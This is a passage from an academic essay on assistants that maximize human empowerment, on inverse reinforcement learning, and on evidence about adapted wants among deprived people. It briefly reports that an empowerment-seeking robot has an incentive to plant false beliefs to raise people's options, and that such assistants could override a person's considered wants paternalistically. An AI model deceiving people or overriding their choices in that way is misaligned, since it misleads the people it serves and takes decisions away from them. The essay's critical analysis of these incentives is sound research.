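I stands for mutual information, which measures, in bits, how much knowing the actions reduces uncertainty about the later state. Because the formula takes a maximum, the result depends on what the agent could do, not on what it usually does.

Suppose a person faces two buttons that open two different doors. If the buttons always work, her empowerment over one step is 1 bit. If each button opens the wrong door a quarter of the time, it falls to about 0.19 bits, and if both buttons open the same door, it is 0. If each action has a certain outcome and she can reach k different states, her empowerment is log₂ k, which is Pattanaik and Xu's count on a logarithmic scale. Empowerment accounts for malaria better than a plain count does, because someone in bed with a fever can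 bring about much less than someone who is well.

Yuqing Du and colleagues applied the idea to assistance in *AvE* (2020). Their assistant learns to increase the empowerment of the human it works with, without any information about the human's goal. Empowerment is hard to compute, so they estimated it roughly by having a simulated human act at random and measuring the spread of the states it ended up in. This worked in small environments but was difficult to extend to larger ones.

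### Training an assistant on what people do

Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, made the method practical by dropping the maximum. They use "effective empowerment", the mutual information between what a person does now and the state of the world some time later, given how she actually behaves. The assistant maximizes total effective empowerment over time, giving less weight to later moments.

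To estimate it, neural networks learn to predict later states in two ways, one using the person's latest action and one ignoring it. The assistant's reward is the logarithm of the ratio of the first prediction to the second. If a later state had a probability of 0.8 given her action and 0.2 without that information, the reward is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. If both probabilities are 0.8, her action made no difference and the reward is zero. The assistant then learns by trial and error to create situations in which her actions matter.

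Myers and colleagues first tested this in a grid where a simulated human walks to a goal and the assistant can move blocks out of the way. With two blocks, their assistant learned more slowly than *AvE* but eventually did about as well. With more blocks, it did much better than *AvE*, which did worse than an assistant that moved at random. They then tested it in Overcooked, a video game in which two players cook together, with a program that imitates human play as the assistant's partner. The scores below are averages over repeated runs.

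| Kitchen layout | Effective empowerment | Inferring the human's reward | *AvE* | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

An assistant that knew nothing about the goal did better than one that tried to infer it. In the cramped kitchen, the assistant that tried to infer the goal did worse than chance. This is good evidence that the method works in games, but weaker evidence that it would help people, because no real person took part.

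Myers and colleagues also proved that, over a long enough horizon, high effective empowerment guarantees the human a minimum average level of success across all the goals she might have. The proof assumes that her possible goals are spread evenly over all the states of the world. Like Pattanaik and Xu's first condition, this assumption treats every outcome equally, so the average can be good even if the person does badly on the few goals that matter most.

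Measuring people's actual behavior also brings back the problem of adaptation. Suppose the later state records only whether the woman went to class. If she never goes, her behavior carries no information, so the class adds 0 bits to her effective empowerment, compared with 0.08 bits if she went one evening in a hundred and 1 bit if she went every second evening. In her case, an assistant trained on this measure would have no more reason to keep the class open than one that served her recorded wants. Myers and colleagues consider it an advantage that their method helps people reach the states they desire rather than every possible state. It probably is for most people, but not for someone whose wants have adapted. The 2005 definition avoids this problem because it counts the class whether or not she attends.

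### From games to code

Ellis and colleagues applied effective empowerment to language models and tested the result with people. They reason that a programmer has little influence on a program while typing its predictable parts, so an assistant should write those and stop when the programmer has a real decision to make. They trained an assistant on code that people or programs had already written. At each point, it learned to continue the code for as long as another model gave the whole continuation a probability above a fixed threshold.

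In the study, 18 programmers each worked with this assistant and an ordinary one, without knowing which was which, and 78 per cent said they would rather use the empowering assistant. It made about 208 suggestions per person, compared with 333 from the ordinary one, and people accepted 8.1 per cent of its suggestions, compared with 6.2 per cent. They also deleted less of what they had accepted. The results are encouraging for a method that needs no ratings, though the sample is small and the tasks were competition puzzles.

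The method uses predictability to identify decisions, which could cause trouble outside programming. If the woman in the village dictates a reply to the charity that runs the class, the most predictable continuation may be a polite refusal, because women like her have usually refused. If she has never treated accepting or refusing as a choice, the refusal looks much like boilerplate, so the assistant may write it for her.

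### Counting goals a person could have

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, go back to what people could do. They avoid learning anyone's actual goals because they think that such goals change and that behavior doesn't identify them. Their robot considers every goal g in a broad set of possible goals and estimates V(g), the probability that the person would reach g if she tried. It allows for her mistakes, her habits and how others are likely to behave. Her power, in bits, is

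W = log₂ Σ V(g)^ζ

where the sum runs over all the goals and ζ is usually 2. Squaring the probabilities rewards reliability. Two outcomes that she can choose between for certain contribute 2 to the sum, while four outcomes that she can reach only half the time contribute 1. The class now counts even if she never attends, because V(g) depends on what would happen if she wanted a certificate.

Because people make mistakes, more options are not always better. Suppose a person is rational enough to pick the option she wants 60 per cent of the time from a menu of six. Six is then about the best menu size for her, and adding more options would lower her power because she would pick wrongly too often.

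In the only learning experiment, a locked door separated a simulated human from most of a small grid. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, open the door and then move out of the way, without being told where the human was going. This shows that the objective can produce helpful behavior in a very simple case with one person.

Heitzig and Potham's follow-up, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026), derives a similar formula from axioms. One axiom, neutrality, requires that power depend only on how attainable the goals are, not on which goals they are. Another is an independence condition much like Pattanaik and Xu's, and the result is similar to theirs, since someone who can reach any of k goals for certain has log₂ k bits of power. The paper is theoretical and leaves testing to later work.

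*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a large study of real conversations with AI assistants, reports that optimizing for short-term user satisfaction may undermine people's long-term empowerment. This is a reason to look for alternatives to satisfaction as a training goal. The paper uses "empowerment" loosely to mean clarity, confidence and the ability to act on one's values, so its findings don't support any particular formula for empowerment.

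### Ten soaps and a school

The main weakness of all these measures is that they ignore how much the options matter. Suppose the village shop sells one brand of soap and there is no class. A system that maximizes people's options can either stock nine more brands or open the class. Ten brands of soap give the woman log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, while the choice of whether to attend the class gives her 1 bit, so the system stocks the soap.

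Allowing for mistakes narrows the gap between the two scores but doesn't close it. For someone who picks correctly 60 per cent of the time from six options, Heitzig and Potham's formula gives about 1.0 bits for a choice among ten soaps and 0.6 for a choice between school and no school.

A better reply is that the horizon was too short. A certificate might lead to twelve different jobs, while staying at home leads to one life much like her present one. Over several years the class gives her 13 outcomes, or 3.7 bits, which is more than the soap gives her. This is a strength of measuring what people can bring about in the long run, because schooling opens up other options and soap doesn't.

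But the answer now depends on how the designer describes the world. If a person buys soap once a month and the description records every purchase, ten brands produce a trillion possible histories in a year, or about 40 bits. If it records only that the person is clean, the choice of brand adds no bits. Heitzig and Potham list the level of detail in the robot's model and the choice of possible goals among the things that could go wrong. To count ten soaps as one outcome but twelve jobs as separate outcomes, the designer has to judge which differences matter.

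The designer could instead give goals different weights. Suppose each brand of soap counts as 1 and a certificate counts as w. Nine more brands raise the sum in the formula from 1 to 10, and the class raises it from 1 to 1 + w, so the class raises it more only if w is greater than 9. Heitzig and Potham mention that the robot could form beliefs about people's actual goals and weight each goal by how likely it is. In the village, that would give the certificate a very low weight, because few women there want one. Nussbaum's list or the thresholds that define London and Heidari's Q* would give it a higher weight, but that weight would come from someone's view of what matters in a life.

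Heitzig and Potham deliberately avoid such lists, saying that compiling one is difficult and requires a machine to understand a great deal about what things mean to people. They are probably right about the difficulty, but a robot without a list still makes a value judgment, because it treats a brand of soap and a school certificate as worth the same.

### Options nobody takes up

Even if the designer gets the weights right and the class opens, the woman may not go. Defenders of this approach can reply that she is no worse off, that she may change her mind, and that her daughter may attend. This reply is weaker, as it was for Nussbaum's list, if the class uses money the women would rather spend on a water pump.

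Another problem is that V(g) measures her chance of getting a certificate if she had that goal, whether or not she could come to have it. On some accounts, adaptation is the loss of exactly that ability. The woman might have a high score for the certificate because the class is free, nobody would punish her and she is clever enough to pass, even though going never occurs to her. Heitzig and Potham expect their robot to provide useful information and teach skills, which might help, but they haven't tested this conjecture.

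People also sometimes want to give up options. Myers and colleagues point out that having a child makes it harder for a couple to travel, and that nobody wants an assistant to discourage people from having children for that reason. The woman in the village may likewise want to commit her evenings to her sister's children. An assistant that maximizes options would then be paternalistic in a new way, because it would work against her considered want in order to protect choices she doesn't value.

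In Heitzig and Potham's analysis, their robot is less intrusive than it may seem. If a person gives an order that can't be undone, the robot asks for confirmation and then obeys, because refusing forever would stop her from reaching that goal. In one of their examples, where people give the wrong order 10 per cent of the time, it asks once. But the robot would withhold the means of self-harm unless it estimated that she most probably wouldn't use them.

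The robot might also mislead people. If each woman would be safe from gossip only when most of the others attended, the robot could raise everyone's power by making each believe the others were going. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge this incentive and suggest penalizing the robot for creating false beliefs.

### Whose options?

Giving one person more options can leave someone else with fewer. If the woman goes to class, somebody else has to cook in the evening. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) studied this with simulated agents in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*. They generated 400 small grids, each with a user, an assistant that served only the user, and a bystander with its own goals. They counted the bystander as disempowered if the assistant left it with less effective empowerment than an assistant acting at random would have.

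This happened in 27 to 56 per cent of grids when the assistant maximized the user's empowerment, depending on what the assistant could do, and in 49 to 96 per cent when it inferred and pursued the user's goal. The highest figure came from assistants that could freeze the bystander in place. In some grids the bystander began trapped in a corner behind a box, and the assistant learned to leave the box there because moving it didn't benefit the user.

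Maximizing options therefore did less harm to others than inferring goals when assistants were most capable, but the difference was negligible when they were least capable. A preliminary fix was to maximize the sum of both people's empowerment. In 106 grids where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, this raised the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent and made no significant difference in the rest. It also made the user less successful. Yang and colleagues note that there is no correct way to weight the two.

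Heitzig and Potham choose a weighting that strongly favors people with little power. Suppose a wife has one option and her husband has eight, so she has 0 bits of power and he has 3. If the robot can give her a second option by removing four of his, they will have 1 bit and 2 bits. The plain sum is 3 bits either way. Heitzig and Potham's robot instead adds up 2^−W across people, where W is each person's power in bits, and picks the smaller total. Here the total falls from 1.125 to 0.75, so the robot makes the change. Under the same weighting, it won't take away one person's last either-or choice to give any number of options to someone who already has a choice.

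This considerably protects a woman in the wife's position, but only if the robot can tell who has little power, and it still judges that by counting options. If the shop stocks ten brands of soap, a woman who has never been to school has 3.3 bits of power, while a man with eight ways of earning a living has 3, so the robot has a reason to move options from her to him.

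## Can a learner tell an adapted want from a restricted choice?

Baber thinks most women who seem to have adapted are making the best of poor options, while Nussbaum thinks many of them have come to want less. If a learner could tell which was true of a particular woman, its designers would at least know which problem they had. It can do this only if the explanation is identifiable, meaning that unlimited data of the kind available would single it out.

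### Ninety choices and three stories

Suppose a woman chooses each working day between sewing at home and a job at a factory, and she picks home work 90 times in 100. Many learners interpret such a record with the softmax rule, which assumes that people usually pick the better option but sometimes don't. With two options, it is the Bradley-Terry formula that reward models use, with one number, β, added:

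P(job) = 1 / (1 + e^(β(V(home) − V(job))))

where V is the value of each option to her and β, her rationality, measures how consistently she picks the better one. If β is 1, a split of 90 to 10 means that V(home) − V(job) is ln 9, or about 2.2. The learner concludes that she prefers home work by 2.2.

At least three stories fit the record equally well:

- Story A: she values home work more than the job by 2.2.
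- Story B: she values the job more by 1, but her family would make her suffer a loss of 3.2 for taking it.
- Story C: she once valued the job more by 1, but her family kept her from it for years, and she now wants it 3.2 less.

These are the three women who didn't apply to the village factory, now with numbers. B is the restricted choice and C is the adaptive preference. In every story the job scores 2.2 lower than the alternative, so another thousand days of the same choices would only measure that gap more precisely.

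### Rewards that fit the same choices

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell note that many reward functions make the same behavior optimal. As a rule of thumb, they suggest choosing the one under which the observed behavior beats the alternatives by the widest margin. The rule sensibly avoids the useless answer that the person values nothing. For the woman who sews at home, however, it pushes the learner towards story A, because it favors rewards that make home work look much better than the job.

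Frequencies carry more information than a bare list of best actions, since a woman who stays home 90 times in 100 presumably cares more than one who does so 60 times. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out how much ambiguity remains. Their model is a softmax rule for someone who looks ahead, so her choices depend on what an action gives her now and on where it leads. They proved that the rewards consistent with her behavior are exactly those of the form

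f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s, a) v(s′)

Here f(s, a) is the immediate reward for action a in state s, π(a|s) is how often she takes that action in that state, λ is the amount of randomness in her choices (1 in this example), T gives the probability of each next state s′, and γ discounts the future. The function v is the value she can expect from each state onwards, and every choice of v gives rewards that fit her behavior. With 50 states and two actions in each, there are 100 rewards to find, but her behavior supplies only one independent number per state, which leaves the 50 values of v free.

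The woman at home makes the same choices in stories A and B, so her choices don't determine how much she values life after taking the job. With γ = 0.9, if life after a day at the factory is worth as much to her as life after a day at home, the formula gives the job itself a value 2.2 below home work, as in story A. If life after a day at the factory is worth about 3.56 less because her family is angry, the formula gives the job itself a value 1 above home work, as in story B.

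Some researchers now estimate the whole set of rewards that fit the behavior and postpone selecting one, an approach described in *Offline Inverse RL* by Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli. For this woman, the set would include all three stories. This set describes the evidence accurately, but a system that has to act on her behalf will eventually need to select one story or find an action that is acceptable under all three.

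### Opening the job

Cao and colleagues also found that an observer can remove the ambiguity, recovering the reward up to a constant, by seeing a person act on the same reward under two different discount factors or in two sufficiently different environments. A program can't easily change how much a woman cares about the future, but it can change her circumstances. For example, the factory could hold a place for her, pay for childcare and win over her family, so that the penalty disappears.

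| Story | Takes the job now | Just after the job opens | Some years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: prefers home work | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| B: faces a penalty | 10% | 73% | 73% |
| C: has adapted | 10% | 10% | 10%, or higher if her want returns |

This separates story B from the other two quickly. If the learner starts with the three stories equally likely and the woman turns down the job on each of the first three days, the probability of story B falls from 33 per cent to about 1 per cent. Stories A and C are then at about 49 per cent each, and further refusals won't change the odds between them because refusals are equally likely under both.

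The theorem doesn't help with story C because it requires the same reward in both environments, and an adapted woman's reward has changed because of her environment. A learner that assumed a fixed reward would mistake her for the woman in story A.

Waiting to see whether she starts taking the job would not settle the question. Suppose that after two years she takes it half the time, so the gap has closed from 2.2 to zero. We would expect this under story C if an old want is returning. But the new option may instead have created the want, if she took the job on a few slow days, made friends there and got used to having her own money. In that case story A was true at the start, and the learner that recorded a gap of 2.2 was right about her at the time.

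Story B can also produce a slow rise if the woman holds back at first, like the people Baber describes who doubt that a scheme will work. If she still expects half the penalty, the job is worth 0.6 less to her than home work, and she takes it about 35 per cent of the time. As her fear fades, that share rises towards 73 per cent. The learner would see much the same curve as for a woman whose want was slowly returning.

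A further experiment that would help a little is to offer women who have always worked at the factory equally generous support to work at home. If they drift towards home work over two years, wants in this place probably follow whatever people have recently been helped to do. A drift towards the factory among women who had been kept out of it would then be weak evidence that deprivation had suppressed their wants. If only the women who had been kept out changed, story C would look more likely, though people might simply learn to like the factory.

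How much the ambiguity matters depends on the definition of an adaptive preference. Elster would have to distinguish a returning want from a new one. Khader's condition that the preference might change in better conditions is met whether the want is returning or new, as long as the woman's preference does change.

### When her reasoning is unknown too

All of this assumes that the learner knows how the woman's values turn into choices. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns any reward function into behavior and contains all the person's biases and mistakes. The learner sees only the behavior p(R) and has to infer both R and p from it.

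Their first theorem is that any reward function fits any behavior, given a suitable planner. If the planner ignores the reward and always produces the observed behavior, every reward fits. They also draw on a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues about corrupted rewards. Whatever a machine does without knowing the reward, its loss under some reward is at least half the largest loss possible for any machine under any reward.

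Scientists often face more explanations than their data can separate, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann tested whether that would work here. They measured the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and compared three absurd explanations with the sensible one. Applied to the woman who sews, the absurd ones are that:

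1. she wants nothing at all, and simply does what she does;
2. her only want at each moment is to do whatever she then does, and she does it;
3. she wants to avoid whatever she does, and always chooses the worst action available.

These explanations are about as short as any explanation can be. Suppose the shortest program for her behavior is 10,000 bits long. Running the planner on the reward must produce that behavior, so if the instructions for running it take 50 bits, no planner and reward pair can be shorter than about 9,950 bits. Each absurd pair consists of the program for her behavior plus a few instructions, which makes it about 10,050 bits long. A preference for short explanations therefore gives a learner no reason to reject the absurd pairs.

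Armstrong and Mindermann think the sensible explanation is longer still, because it has to specify her biases in detail, and people's judgments about what counts as a bias vary. They cite a 1984 study by Joan Miller in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations for the same behavior. They give arguments for this conjecture about length but don't claim a proof. The argument also depends on choosing a reasonable programming language, since in a contrived one any explanation could be short.

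Even if the conjecture is false and the sensible explanation is the shortest, simplicity barely favors it over its mirror image, because reversing both the reward and the planner takes only two minus signs. A woman who wants to work at home and pursues that goal well behaves exactly like a woman who hates working at home and reliably acts against her own wants.

Observing her in more environments doesn't help either, because someone can reverse the explanation of her behavior in all of them at once. Story C has a less far-fetched version of this problem. It says that her value for the job has fallen by 3.2, but someone could equally say that she still values the job at 1 above home work and that years of exclusion have left her with a habit of marking down by 3.2 anything her family once forbade. Both descriptions predict that she will turn the job down when it opens. If she later changes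 her mind, her want has returned under the first description, and her habit has worn off under the second.

The difference matters to a system that serves her values, because it should help her stay at home on the first description and get to the factory on the second. Bruckner would accept the first if she endorsed her preference on reflection. Harsanyi might count the habit as careless reasoning and accept the second. They disagree partly about which half of the explanation to call her values, and we can't settle that by observing her choices.

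Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs "normative assumptions" that behavior alone can't supply, about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational. They are fairly hopeful about finding some, because people judge one another's wants and mistakes all the time and often agree. With adaptation, though, this agreement may be part of the problem. If everyone in the village thinks a sensible woman sews at home, a learner that relied on their judgments would find nothing odd in story A.

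### Wrong about the options

Learners used in practice always start with assumptions, so results for a learner that assumes nothing exaggerate the difficulty they face. It is more useful to know how far an ordinary assumption can mislead a learner when that assumption is slightly wrong.

In story B, the mistaken assumption is that the woman could take the job without suffering for it. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021) studied errors of this kind in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*. In their example, a shopper buys an expensive, flashy packet of peanuts because she hasn't noticed a cheaper, fuller one. A robot that assumes she considered both concludes that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

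They tested such errors in four small simulated grids with patches of lava. A simulated person demonstrated her best available route, and a robot inferred her reward from it, once with the right list of her options and once with a wrong one. Regret is the true reward the robot lost by using the wrong list. Each row below averages 24 trials.

| Is the best option open to the person? | The robot's list of her options | Mean regret |
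|---|---|---|
| Yes | Too short | 0.04 |
| Yes | Too long | −0.04 |
| Yes | Some missing, some wrongly added | −0.001 |
| No | Too long | 0.228 |
| No | Some missing, some wrongly added | 2.059 |

When the person could take the best option, errors in the list hardly mattered on average. They raised the average regret when she couldn't, which is the situation of anyone whose choice is restricted. Even then the median regret was zero, so most errors did no harm. A few very large regrets, the worst of them 24.7, produced the high average in the last row.

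The disasters happen because the learner can infer the opposite of the truth. Suppose the woman's real options are sewing at home for very little money and carrying bricks at a kiln that has injured several of her neighbors, and she chooses sewing. The learner's list of her options omits the kiln and wrongly includes jobs in a shop and an office. Sewing has the worst pay and the longest hours on that list, so the learner infers that she likes low pay and long hours. If the list had included the kiln, the learner would at least have inferred that she was avoiding something worse.

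Freedman and colleagues suggest erring towards a long list of options. The advice seems sound, since it makes the last row less likely, but it works less well for people without good options. When someone couldn't take the best option, a list that was too long still did harm on average.

They also proved that errors cancel out on average if the robot is as likely to overestimate the person's options as to underestimate them, and she would choose the same thing from either list. Neither condition is likely to hold for deprived people. Designers who take their own options as normal will repeatedly overestimate, and a woman in story B would choose differently if she had the options they imagine. A robot can notice a mistake when someone does something that isn't on its list, but sewing at home is on everyone's list, so the robot wouldn't notice its mistake about her.

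In a fifth grid, the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, although a route that never reached it would have avoided the lava. The robot assumed that she had considered and rejected the other routes, and its regret was 0.666. She resembles the poor people Sen describes, who never think of asking for more. The model assumes that not thinking of an option removes it from her list without changing what she wants, which is disputed. Baber would accept this assumption, but someone who thinks that no longer considering an option is part of ceasing to want it would reject it.

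All of this happened in toy environments, and Freedman and colleagues say that choosing the lists at random, as they mostly did, isn't realistic.

### Wrong about the consequences

In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) asked how accurate a learner's model of behavior has to be before its conclusions are safe. They proved that if the learner wants to rank every possible way of behaving by how well it serves the person, the softmax model tolerates an error in β and no other error. If the woman's β is really 2, her preference for home work is 1.1 rather than 2.2, but the ranking stays the same. If the learner only needs to know what is best for her, it can assume softmax and still be right as long as she picks the best action most often. The older assumption that people always choose optimally tolerates no errors.

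These guarantees disappear if the learner is wrong about what her actions lead to. Suppose that taking the job causes a quarrel at home nine times in ten. Her choices reveal only the job's average value, which is 2.2 below home work. The job could be 2.2 worse with or without a quarrel, or it could be 2.56 worse with a quarrel and 1 better without one. If the program cuts quarrels to one time in ten, she would still take the job 10 per cent of the time under the first reward, but about 66 per cent of the time under the second.

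Skalse and Abate proved a stronger result. Under the standard models, rewards that fit behavior in one environment can be as far apart as possible in another, even if the two environments are almost the same. This can happen when large rewards nearly cancel. If a day without a quarrel were worth 1,000 to the woman and a day with one −113.6, the average with quarrels on 90 per cent of days would still be −2.2. If quarrels fell to 89 per cent, the job would be about 8.9 better than home work, and she would almost never stay at home. Skalse and Abate found a similar problem when the learner is wrong about how heavily a person discounts the future.

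These theorems concern what a learner can guarantee and don't show how often it will go wrong in practice. A designer can reasonably dismiss a reward of 1,000 for a quiet evening, but a woman who would like the job if it caused no trouble at home is an ordinary case, and the learner can't rule that case out from her current choices.

Some earlier evidence is more encouraging. According to Skalse and Abate, Chan and colleagues ran experiments in 2021 and confirmed that a wrong model of behavior can cause large errors in the inferred reward, but they also found that the errors shrink as the model improves. A learner that knew about the family's objections should therefore do better with story B, though that knowledge wouldn't help it with story C.

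### Khader's three mistakes, made by a machine

The human observers in Khader's book mistake the effects of social constraints for facts about people's psychology, overlook trade-offs, and fail to recognize unfamiliar ways of living well. A machine can make all of these mistakes, though not always in the same direction as the human observers.

Suppose a woman stays at home because her family would punish her for working. A development worker may mistake her restricted choice for an adapted want and decide that she lacks ambition. A learner that overlooks the penalty will conclude that she likes being at home. Both treat an obstacle outside her as a fact about her mind, but the worker will try to change her mind, while the learner will help her stay at home.

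A learner can misread a trade-off when its model leaves out something the person cares about. Khader describes a woman who accepts the risk of HIV because refusing would anger her husband. Suppose protecting her health is worth 4 to her, and avoiding the loss of income and safety that would follow a refusal is worth 5. With β equal to 1, she accepts the risk about 73 per cent of the time. If the learner's model includes her health but not her husband's reaction, it has to give her health a value of −1, as though she preferred being at risk. Adding his reaction to the model isn't enough, because the learner can separate the two values only if the data include times when her health was at stake and her income wasn't, or the other way round.

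A learner that takes choices at face value seldom makes the third mistake, because it assumes that people live as they want to. Designers introduce the mistake when they teach a learner to suspect adaptation. Suppose 100 women each spent 90 of 100 days at home, and 60 of them fit story A, 25 story B and 15 story C. A rule that flagged them all as adapted would be wrong about 85. If the job opened and the 25 women in story B left the group, the rule would still be wrong about 60 of the remaining 75, the women whose lives suit them. Unless something else distinguishes the 15 women in story C, the rule can't flag them without also flagging those 60.

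A development worker starts with more prejudices than a learner that works only from records of behavior, but he has the advantage because he can discover his mistake by talking to the women.

### Reasons, neighbors and histories

The easiest way to detect story B is to ask a woman for her reasons, as in the interviews that Edelman and colleagues describe. But she has to be able to speak safely, and she may give one answer to a friend and another on a phone that her husband reads. On Armstrong and Mindermann's account, speech is behavior too, so believing her requires another normative assumption. Most people would accept that assumption, but it is least reliable for people who have something to fear from telling the truth.

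The reasons the women give are less useful for telling story A from story C, because both women will sincerely say they like working at home. The woman in story C may remember wanting the job as a girl, which would be good evidence. But she may have forgotten, or may describe it as a childish idea she grew out of, and plenty of people in story A could say the same about some job.

A learner could also compare her with women elsewhere. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) examines when observers can recover a reward, up to a constant, by watching two or more people who share it but act in different environments. Suppose that in the next village, where no family ever kept women from the factory, 73 of every 100 women take the job. In her village, only 10 of every 100 take the job, even after it opens to them and the penalties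 end. If the women in the two villages would otherwise have had the same wants, the years of exclusion account for the 63-point difference.

That "if" assumes what the comparison was supposed to show, since the first village may always have had a different way of life. Even if the assumption is true, it doesn't identify which women adapted. About 27 of the 90 who refuse the job would have refused it anyway, so for each of the 90, a learner could only say there is a 70 per cent chance that she would have taken it if she had grown up next door.

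Robeyns's LibreTexts survey reports a comparison of this sort by Tania Burchardt, who used a study of British people born in 1970. Among sixteen-year-olds who were able to stay in full-time education, past deprivation strongly influenced whether they chose to. Robeyns recommends looking for such differences by class, caste or gender, but she warns that finding them doesn't always let researchers "launder" the data and recover what people would have wanted otherwise. Burchardt's result might also reflect some burden of staying on that the data left out, which would make it partly a case of restricted choice.

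The best evidence would be a record of the same woman's choices before, during and after the exclusion. If she took the job 73 per cent of the time before the exclusion and 10 per cent of the time once she knew the penalties had ended, stories A and B would both be wrong. Her want would have changed, though not necessarily because of the exclusion. She might have had children or grown tired of factories. The next village could also help separate these causes. If the share of women taking the job there fell from 73 to 50 per cent over the same years, ordinary changes would account for 23 of the 63 points, leaving 40 attributable to the exclusion. Field studies in which people's options actually changed seldom have records from before the exclusion.

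Many deprived people have no record of choices from before they were restricted. The woman who left school at eleven was never free to choose whether to study, and a girl born after the village closed the factory to women never wanted or refused a job there. A learner would have to take their starting point from other people, and so assume that the deprived people would have been like them.

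## How far do deprived people's wants adapt?

If a learner can't tell whether a woman has adapted, it could still start from how common adaptation is among people in her position. Suppose 100 women turn down a factory job that is now safe for them to take. If 60 of them have adapted, it makes sense to keep the offer open and ask questions. If only 5 have, doing so would mostly bother women who already have what they want.

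No study discussed here reports such a share. Most don't measure wants, and writers on adaptation often cite a study of satisfaction, aspirations or preferences as evidence about one of the others. Satisfaction is how content someone says she is, an aspiration is something she hopes or plans to achieve, and a preference is how she ranks her options. These can change independently. The woman in the village could be content with her evenings and still take the class if it came on good terms, or she could have no plans to study and be miserable. Disabled people's high ratings of their own lives raised the same difficulty.

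### The widows of Singur

Sen's best-known evidence is about health. In 1944, the year after the Bengal famine, the All-India Institute of Hygiene and Public Health surveyed people in Singur, near Calcutta. Among widowers, 48.5 per cent described themselves as ill or in "indifferent" health, compared with 2.5 per cent of widows. Nearly all of the gap came from the vaguer answer, "indifferent", which 45.6 per cent of widowers and no widows chose. Widows in rural Bengal generally had less food and medical care than men, so Sen took their answers as a sign that they had come to accept their condition as normal.

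The survey shows that the two groups described their health very differently. The figures Sen quotes don't include an independent measure of the same people's health, such as a doctor's examination, so they don't show that the widows were mistaken. Widowers could often remarry and widows often could not, so the men who were still widowers may have been older and frailer. Some widows may also have known they were unwell but seen no use in complaining to a stranger.

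Sen later compared reports of illness across Indian states. Kerala has long had the country's highest life expectancy and a well-educated population, yet its people report far more illness than those of Bihar, where lives are shorter. Americans report more still. Life expectancy doesn't depend on what people say about themselves, so it provides an independent check on these reports. The comparison suggests that people who see doctors more often and have more schooling notice and name more illness. This is good evidence that self-reports can mislead, though the cause may be a lack of medical knowledge rather than resignation.

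Neither comparison measures wants. A widow who calls her health fine might still gladly accept treatment if a clinic offered it. The evidence matters most for a system that acts on what people report or request. A program that assigned clinic appointments by how ill people said they were would have given nearly all the appointments to the widowers of Singur, whether the widows had adapted or were only keeping quiet.

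### Getting used to being poor

*Adaptation, Poverty and Well-Being* (Clark 2009) reviewed the case for adaptation from a development studies perspective. Clark concluded that the evidence gives only "limited support for the adaptation argument" and is hard to interpret (quoted in Robeyns's LibreTexts survey). He also points out that development writers use adaptation to dismiss utility-based theories but seldom discuss what it would mean for the capability approach itself.

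Much of the stronger evidence comes from panel surveys, which return to the same people year after year. The most direct test is *Adaptation to Poverty in Long-Run Panel Data* (Andrew Clark, D'Ambrosio and Ghislandi, 2014), which uses a German survey to see whether people become more satisfied the longer they are poor. The data cover almost 54,000 adults between 1985 and 2012, who rated their satisfaction with life from 0 to 10 in yearly interviews. People counted as poor if their household income, adjusted for household size, was below 60 per cent of the national median.

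The study compared each person with herself in other years, so a gloomy temperament doesn't distort the result. Life satisfaction was 0.138 points lower when a person was just below the poverty line than when she wasn't poor, which is about the size of the boost from marrying. It fell further with the depth of poverty, by 0.429 points times her income shortfall as a share of the poverty line. For someone on half the poverty line, the total drop is about 0.35, roughly the same as after a separation. The average poor person in the data was 24 per cent below the line, which gives a drop of about 0.24.

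Clark and colleagues looked for adaptation by following 8,115 spells of poverty from the year they began. If people got used to being poor, a loss of 0.25 in the first year should shrink towards zero by the fifth, but the loss stayed between roughly 0.2 and 0.3 however long the poverty lasted. Only women who had been poor for five years or more showed a significant recovery, and it was partial. It came from those who were at least 60 when they became poor, and Clark and colleagues suspect a link with widowhood.

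They then tried several ways of explaining the result away:

- Perhaps people were adapting while their poverty deepened, so that one change hid the other. Allowing for how poor they were each year made no difference.
- Perhaps the study had only rediscovered that people don't get used to unemployment. But fewer than a tenth of the spells began with a job loss, and those people recovered more than the others, probably because many found work while remaining poor.
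- Perhaps resilient people both adapt and escape poverty early, leaving behind those who can't adapt. Dropping the shorter spells left the pattern just as flat.

The study's method can detect adaptation where it exists. Clark, Diener and colleagues had earlier used the German panel to study other events, and could not rule out that people's satisfaction recovers completely after divorce, widowhood or a layoff. But they found little sign of recovery from unemployment among men. Adaptation to poverty therefore looks more like adaptation to unemployment than to bereavement.

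Studies disagree about whether people adapt to changes in income in general. Rafael Di Tella and colleagues, also using the German survey, found that people adapt fully within four years. Clark and colleagues reply that only a small minority of those changes took anyone into poverty, and that the changes included rises as well as falls. *People do not adapt* uses German data up to 2015 and British data up to 2017 to estimate the effects of present and past household income together, and finds no adaptation.

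Ten years of answers to the British Household Panel Survey fall somewhere between these positions. Among people with the same current income, those whose income had risen over several years were no more satisfied with their finances than those whose income had been steady, which suggests they had got used to the rise. Those whose income had fallen remained less satisfied than those with steady incomes. People seem to adapt to gains more readily than to losses, whereas Sen's argument is about people who adapt to having little.

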